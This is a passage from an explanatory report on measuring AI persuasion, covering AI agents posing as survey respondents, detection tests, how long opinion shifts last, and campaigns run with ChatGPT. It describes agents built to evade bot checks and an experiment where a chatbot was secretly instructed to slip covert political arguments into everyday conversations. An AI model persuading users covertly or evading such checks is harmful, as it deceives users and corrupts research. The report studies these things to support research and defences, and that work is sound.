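This looks like an extreme demand effect, although in a second experiment, on welfare, the exaggeration was only about 3 points. If equal shares of both groups are AI respondents, the result of a mixed sample is:

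measured effect = share of people × effect on people + share of AI respondents × effect on AI respondents

With 10% AI respondents, the 9-point difference would become 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points.

In a study of persuasive chatbots, AI respondents could bias the result in either direction. One that guesses the hypothesis may report a large change of opinion, while another may stick to its first answer to stay in character. If 10% of the sample did the latter, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 9. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that AI models may react to experimental conditions in systematically different ways, particularly in unfamiliar tasks. Researchers therefore can't assume that AI answers only add noise.

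#### How common is it?

Westwood showed that AI respondents are possible and cost about five cents a survey, but did not measure how many there are. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, which checks identities and devices and follows each account over time. One of its authors works for Prolific, which runs such a platform, and another used to advise it.

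Prolific also paid for a study that found few AI respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The exception was Amazon's MTurk, at about 16%. The researchers suspected older scripted bots, because the flagged answers were much worse than those a modern chatbot gives. Westwood replied that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

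The best independent evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, to measure how often real humans fail. Five tests worked well, and the researchers used those on seven platforms.

| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
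|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. This is good news for the AI persuasion experiments that recruited on Prolific, though those from early 2025 or before faced weaker AI agents anyway. The figures may overstate the number of AI respondents, because people at home could fail the checks by looking up answers or pasting text.

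AI respondents can change survey results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

Human dishonesty is an older problem and may still be a larger one. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people swap tips for getting into paid surveys and buy other people's MTurk accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Participants who can't follow a chatbot's argument are unlikely to be persuaded by it, so they would usually make the chatbot look less persuasive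 than it is.

Surveys that anyone can open from a public link are especially vulnerable to fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one from September 2025 for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

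#### Which checks still work?

The five successful tests look for things that AI agents do differently from people, instead of things they do badly.

| Test | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Typing pattern | Typing that is too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, or unusual pasting |
| Reverse shibboleth | Success at a task that is easy for an AI model but very hard for a person |
| Hidden instructions (two tests) | An unlikely answer that only invisible text on the page asks for |
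| reCAPTCHA v3 | Behaviour on the page that Google's software rates as automated |

The typing test alone caught every commercial AI agent that worked without human help, and wrongly flagged none of the people tested in person. It did less well when a person assisted the agent. With human help, ChatGPT Atlas got past all five tests in a third of its attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were. A seventh designer knew all of them, and that agent was never caught, though it didn't face reCAPTCHA. Researchers should therefore vary their tests and keep them secret. The seventh agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would lose money, but someone who wants to sway a particular study may not care about the cost.

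These tests may miss people who use AI for only part of a survey. In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that many had consulted a chatbot. In a persuasion experiment, a participant could paste each of the chatbot's arguments into ChatGPT and send back the reply, then rate the speed limit afterwards without having read either side of the debate.

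The timing of the tests also matters. If researchers check typing during the conversation and the control group has no conversation, they will remove AI respondents only from the chatbot group, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. Testing everyone before random assignment avoids this, but it can't catch a participant who types her own answers at first and switches to ChatGPT once the debate begins.

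## How long does the change last?

Most of the results so far come from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of weekly conversations between people and AI models, notes that existing studies often measure opinion only right after a single exposure.

People who are asked for an opinion often form one from whatever comes to mind most easily, which tends to be something recent. After ten minutes of accident figures, our resident rates the speed limit at 60. A week later, late for work and stuck behind a slow van, she may rate it at 52 even though she still remembers the figures. Part of her first rating came from priming, meaning the chatbot had brought some considerations to the front of her mind. But if it also told her something new, that information may still affect her opinion a month later. A survey taken straight after the conversation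 can't separate the effect of priming from the effect of new information.

Engagement counts don't measure how long a change of opinion lasts. A platform records a like once, and the like usually stays in the total even if the reader returns to their old opinion a few days later. As new people see the post, the total can keep growing while the effect on earlier readers disappears.

### Adverts, opinion pieces and doorstep conversations

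Some political messages lose their effect quickly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the Texas governor's 2006 re-election campaign. They randomly assigned when the adverts started in each media market and how many ran, and tracked opinion with telephone polls. This let them compare places where adverts were running with places where they had run earlier or not at all. The effects on voting preferences, which J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* describes as strong but short-lived, disappeared within about a week.

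A short-lived effect can still matter if the timing is right. An advert that shifts people's views for three days is nearly useless months before an election but may be valuable the day before.

The effects of newspaper opinion pieces last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited about 3,600 people on MTurk and randomly assigned them to read either nothing or one of five libertarian articles on subjects such as a flat tax. Reading an article immediately moved people's attitudes towards the author's position by about 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, depending on the article. About half of this effect remained after 10 days, and about the same amount after 30.

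The researchers had expected a further decline between the second and third surveys. They suggest that the immediate effect combined priming, which faded within days, with information, which lasted. People might also repeat an old answer because they remember giving it, so the researchers gave some participants a distraction task in the 10-day survey.

The effects of fact-checks also fade. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects the results of eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election season. The original article reported that 66% of the effect on people's beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. The corrected figures are 49% and 34%, and the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero (95% interval −7% to 76%).

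Long conversations between people have produced some of the most durable effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This is one reason Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose professional canvassers as opponents for AI.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known early study of AI persuasion found that the change barely faded. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

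In the first of two studies, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers surveyed participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change from their answers right after the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 2.3, which makes a large rebound unlikely.

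In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules described in the article did not match those used in the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Their revised abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later. The follow-ups were part of the first study, so the evidence on duration comes from the smaller group.

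Other researchers have reproduced the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the original paper's results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Neither figure measures how long the change lasts.

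*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) included a follow-up about a month later, for which 872 believers returned. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot scored 3.3 points lower than the control group on general belief in conspiracies, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.6. The effect seems to have lasted, but it was small and only just statistically significant.

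A study can also find "no detectable decay" even if much of the effect has faded. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether conversations with AI could make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately after the conversation and two weeks later, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs from about −0.09 to 0.09. The experiment therefore can't rule out that nearly half the effect had disappeared.

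### Half-life or lasting remainder?

Effects on political attitudes fade more clearly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42%.

Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, and 40% of the effect, or 4 points, remains after 30 days. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, which is called exponential decay, it has a half-life, the time it takes to fall by half:

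share remaining = 0.5^(days ÷ half-life)

half-life = 30 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.4) ≈ 23 days

The same two measurements are also consistent with a very different explanation, in which 60% of the effect came from priming and vanished within days, while the other 40% came from information and will last. The last column below assumes that the temporary part halves every two days.

| Days after the conversation | Steady exponential decay | Fast drop to a lasting remainder |
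|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 42% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 60 | 16% | 40% |
| 180 | 0.4% | 40% |

After six months, 0.04 points of the original 10-point change in opinion remain if it decays at a steady rate, and 4 points remain if it levels off after the first 30 days. An evaluator who measured opinion only at the start and after 30 days can't tell which to expect.

A third measurement can distinguish between the curves. At 10 days they differ by about 3 points, which a large study could detect. At six months they differ by about 4 points, but fewer participants will return by then.

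Coppock and colleagues' study of opinion pieces shows why the extra survey is useful. About half the effect remained after 10 days, and about half was still there after 30. If the effect had kept halving every 10 days, only an eighth would have been left by day 30, so a fast drop followed by a plateau fits much better, at least for the first month.

If the average levels off at 40% of the original change, each person may have kept 40% of their shift, or 40% of people may have kept all of theirs and the rest none. Persistence was similarly uneven across topics in the fact-checking experiments. Of the six corrections that researchers followed for more than two weeks, one kept almost all of its effect, and the other five had no detectable effect left.

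### Up to ten months later

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. In September 2026, they contacted everyone who had talked to an AI or a human persuader in their experiments. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, between five and ten months after their conversations and, for most, close to ten.

| | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect at the follow-up (points, 95% interval) | Share remaining |
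|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's effect was still detectable, but most of it had gone. An evaluator who reports that AI moves people by 13 points should therefore say when the change was measured, because the same conversations showed an effect of 13 points after 15 minutes and 2 points after most of a year.

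The researchers found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders', though they had some reason to expect it to. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. The results also don't show that the AI's effect lasts longer, because the interval for the human persuaders is wide enough to include a remaining share of 26%.

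The remaining 14% doesn't fit either of the simple curves when compared with the one-month result from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. A half-life of 23 days would have left about 1% after five months and practically nothing after ten, while a permanent remainder would have left about 40%. The interval for the AI's effect is roughly 3% to 26% of its original size, so a fast drop followed by a slow decline looks more likely. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and mostly different issues.

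Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, when participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence in the original experiment to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

Some political effects are still measurable after a few weeks. In a side experiment alongside his research on covert persuasion, Kalla found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations three weeks after people had discussed an assigned issue with a persuasive chatbot. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 3 points.

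It isn't clear why the effects faded so little in Costello and colleagues' study but so much in the political studies. People regularly hear both sides of arguments about public policy, which may pull them back to their old opinions, whereas a believer in an obscure conspiracy theory may seldom hear it defended again. Changes in factual beliefs may also last longer than changes in attitudes. But the effects of fact-checks on beliefs halved within a week, so that can't be the whole explanation.

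### Who comes back?

People who return for a follow-up may be more interested in the topic, or more easily persuaded, than those who don't.

Suppose the chatbot's immediate effect is 10 points among all participants but 12 among those who later return. At the follow-up, the effect among the returners is 6 points. Dividing 6 by 10 suggests that 60% remained, but these particular people kept only half of their original 12 points:

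share remaining among returners = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues avoided this mistake by recalculating the immediate effect from only the conversations they could follow up, which is why their table starts at 12.9 and 7.3 points. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers applied bounds for missing participants. They had not registered the follow-up in advance, which left them more freedom in how to analyse it, but they used the same statistical models as before.

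Matching the groups in this way still gives no information about the people who missed the follow-up. Costello and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that the 14% who missed it had all returned to their original level of belief. The estimated effect was still 12.7 points, although this figure predates the correction of the data.

Comparing the backgrounds of people who returned and people who didn't is a weaker check. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 47 of 53 participants came back after about two weeks, and that dropping out had no significant link to gender. With only six dropouts, the test had little chance of finding one. Gender is also a poor predictor of whether the dropouts had gone back to their old views.

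### Comparing with the control group

Comparing people's follow-up answers only with their own first answers is riskier after a month than in a ten-minute study, because news can change their opinions in the meantime. For example, the council might publish new accident figures two weeks after our speed-limit experiment.

| Average support for the limit | Before | Minutes after | One month after |
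|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| Control group | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The chatbot group is still 7 points above its starting point, but the control group has risen by 4 points without any chatbot, so only 3 points, or 30%, of the effect remain. Without the control group, 70% of the effect would seem to have lasted.

The mistake can also hide a lasting effect. If the news had instead turned people against the limit, the control group might have fallen to 46 and the chatbot group to 50. The chatbot group would then be back where it started, even though the chatbot was still adding 4 points.

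An exploratory analysis in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. Sixty participants had talked to a chatbot that encouraged them to judge actions by moral rules. Two weeks later, their preference for rules had weakened but was still stronger than before the conversation, and the researchers concluded that the effect had persisted. The conclusion could well be right, since moral outlooks may not change much in two weeks, but this comparison can't rule out an effect of answering the same questions repeatedly.

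*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) uses a better comparison. The researchers measured how far each group differed from people who had a neutral conversation, immediately afterwards and again two weeks later, and tested whether that difference had changed.

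## Do effects found in surveys appear in ordinary use?

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through the AI's argument. Outside an experiment, the resident may use a chatbot every day for recipes and work emails and never mention the speed limit, and if the road-safety group texts her a link to its own chatbot, she may delete the message.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller's work from 1992. A voter must first receive a message, and can then accept it or not. In numbers:

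average effect on a population = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Nearly everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, so the experiment measures only the effect on people who receive it. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points in a survey, but only 1% of a town talks to it, average opinion in the town moves by 0.1 points. The effect on people who receive the message may also differ outside the survey, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot tend to have firmer opinions than people who take a survey for money.

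Chen and colleagues tested the second step with 5,198 people. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher moved them by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

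The researchers then added the cost of getting voters' attention, and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they also judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up. A simplified version of the calculation shows why both facts matter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to engage ÷ share of those people who change their minds

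If it costs $6 to get someone into a conversation and 10% of those people change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $60. A chatbot twice as persuasive would cut that to $30, and newer models may well be more persuasive than the one in this experiment, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that they beat professional canvassers. But if the campaign can find only 5,000 people willing to chat, even the chatbot that is twice as persuasive would change at most 1,000 minds.

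### What reach data can show

Engagement metrics are useful for measuring the first step, which is whether people reply and keep talking. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

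If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average effect across all the targeted voters would be:

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

The reply count gives an upper bound on how many people could have had a persuasive conversation, which a survey experiment cannot do. It doesn't show whether the views of the 1,700 people who replied moved by 10 points or not at all. It also leaves out anyone who was swayed by the first text but didn't reply, so the upper bound doesn't cover all of the campaign's possible effects.

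Counts of conversation topics can also help show how often a chatbot has a chance to persuade. According to Anthropic figures cited by Kalla and his colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A chatbot that waits for users to raise an election will have few chances to influence their votes.

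### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski tested both steps together. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. To make switching easier, they let people who already used another chatbot transfer their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform before the experiment began.

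In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The open group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot plainly argued against their view.

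The hidden instruction told the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects.

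After eight weeks, 81% of each group completed the final survey. The open group had its persuasive conversation during this survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
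| Estimated shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

#### Who received the argument?

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without those additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

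Comparing people who received the argument with the 40% who never encountered the topic would not reliably show the argument's effect. People who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may already hold different views on basic income, so the comparison would repeat the mistake in the library leaflet example.

Kalla and colleagues instead kept the randomised groups intact. Among people who completed the final survey, belonging to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% mainly because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side.) If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole group's shift must come from that 51%:

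overall effect = 0.51 × effect on those reached + 0.49 × 0

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

The reported estimate is 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The estimate would be slightly too high if the mentions that didn't argue the assigned side also influenced people.

The same numbers show where the gap between covert and open persuasion comes from. The open conversation had about 10.6 times the effect of the covert remarks, which splits into two parts:

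0.36 ÷ 0.034 ≈ (1 ÷ 0.51) × (0.36 ÷ 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5.3

The covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because they failed to reach some participants, which accounts for a factor of about 2, and partly because they had a weaker effect on those they reached, which accounts for a factor of about 5. So even if every participant had received a covert argument, the open conversation would still have looked far more persuasive. Failure to reach people would probably matter more in ordinary use, since the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economic topics.

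### Do surveys overstate the risk?

Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. They are right if the 0.36 is read as a forecast of how a quietly biased assistant would affect its users. But the experiment changed several things besides moving persuasion out of a survey, and those other changes could account for much of the fivefold difference.

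In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is a different treatment from a sustained argument, and we don't know how much effect a less restrained instruction would have had.

The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of it would remain after a month:

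0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

The covert effect on those reached would then be about half the size of the open effect, instead of a fifth. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

Among participants who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, or two fifths of the open effect. This is weak evidence that timing explains part of the gap, since recent users may differ from others in ways that matter. Demand effects may explain some of the rest, because participants could easily tell what the open chatbot was trying to do.

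Kalla's side experiment gives some idea of what covert persuasion can do when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot, which had secretly been told either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, so hiding the aim evidently doesn't prevent persuasion. The effect was still measurable after three weeks but was no longer detectable by nine weeks.

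Would more covert remarks have worked better? Kalla and colleagues predicted from each person's earlier conversations how many openings they would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if every conversation counted equally, the expected difference between the top and bottom thirds would be only:

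(1.87 − 0.78) × (0.034 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

Other features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. Attitudes towards abortion or a presidential candidate are harder to change than attitudes towards basic income, and those topics come up in fewer conversations. On the other hand, the researchers relied on instructions alone, while a company could also train its model to persuade. Its users also would not have signed a consent form warning them that they might see persuasive information.

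### Users noticed, but kept typing

The covert group was somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each). Yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that tracked only usage would have missed their dissatisfaction, though participants were paid to use the chatbot regularly, which may have kept their message counts up.

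To test whether a more forceful chatbot would put people off, the researchers replayed 437 messages that participants had used to start a conversation and that the covert chatbot had answered with a mention of basic income. DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, answered each message again under the open persuasion instruction. A reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, then scored the original and new replies.

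| Pairs of replies | Covert reply's lead in predicted approval | How often the covert reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| All 437 | 0.41 standard deviations | 67% |
| The 253 in which the open version raised basic income | 0.76 standard deviations | 80% |
| The 184 in which it did not | No clear difference | |

The reward model therefore gave higher scores to replies written under the instruction that had been far less persuasive in the main experiment. An evaluator who ranked the two instructions by predicted approval would rank the less persuasive one first.

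No human rated the replies in this test, and nobody measured how much any reply changed an opinion. The researchers designed the open instruction for a conversation about basic income, so it may have produced clumsy answers when users asked about something else. The low scores may reflect that irrelevance more than a dislike of persuasion. Still, the result suggests a commercial obstacle to mass persuasion. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users will tend to remove long, unrequested political arguments, and keeping them may drive away the people the company wanted to influence.

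### Influence operations with few readers

Reports on covert propaganda usually measure impact by reach and reactions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a network that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed expert institute, whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI called the immediate impact limited because most posts had few views and the institute's accounts had few subscribers. Related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

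OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a six-level framework for the reach of influence operations. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading, while Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs that real audiences noticed.

Such ratings are reasonable evidence of reach if the reactions are real. In another case, OpenAI found that two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes, but the operators had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on their own posts. OpenAI said it would lower its rating if the likes were also fake.

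Low engagement figures mean that distribution failed, but they are weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be with an attentive audience. If only 50 people see a post that persuades one reader in ten, it will win over only five people. In the August case, ChatGPT also had little chance to persuade anyone, because its main job was to write short posts linking to the institute's website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from that site, 34 were copies of other people's work.

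OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists and published nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A count of articles is weaker evidence than a count of likes because it measures what the operators produced, not whether anybody read it. The report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Local employees wrote much of the centre's research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). We could therefore learn little about the AI even from a large readership.

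Some propagandists may care more about attention than belief. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Jackson and Hendrix discuss research on a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about the Ukrainian president. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches, because the campaign's aim was to change what people talk about. Shares and searches measure fairly directly whether it did. But someone who looks up a rumour may be checking whether it is false, so a rise in searches doesn't show that people believed it.

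### Where is all the AI persuasion?

Tadepalli argues that if AI systems were as persuasive in the world as they are in studies, we should see the results by now. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly. A late swing caused by the adverts should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that AI-assisted influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience, citing OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale.

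The election results are weak evidence of the adverts' effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Suppose the adverts gained Republicans half a point after the last polls, while everything else moved the result 4.5 points towards Democrats. The polls would still underestimate Democrats by four points. Any effect the adverts had before the last polls would already be reflected in those polls. AI-generated adverts also differ from the long, responsive conversations that worked best in experiments.

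Tadepalli's evidence about reach is better. Few voters answered the campaign's texts, and few real people noticed most of the influence operations. He attributes this to study participants volunteering their attention, while everyone else can close the window. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Neither argument implies that the experiments mismeasured the effect on people who were paying attention.

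Experiments may also understate what AI could do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) points out that researchers work within ethical limits that a malicious user would ignore. He contrasts GPT-4o, which scored around the 78th percentile in OpenAI's ratings test, with the Zurich accounts, which lied about their identity and reached about the 98th. This comparison doesn't show how much the lying helped, because one percentile comes from grades and the other from deltas, but the point about ethical limits doesn't depend on it.

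Linch nevertheless places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, because he gives more weight to its modest visible effects than to the experiments. This is consistent with his broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention and building relationships. By that definition, an AI that writes excellent arguments but can't get people to read them is a poor persuader, and low view counts can be evidence that it lacks this skill. That evidence is ambiguous, though, because a new account with no followers will get few views whoever writes its posts.
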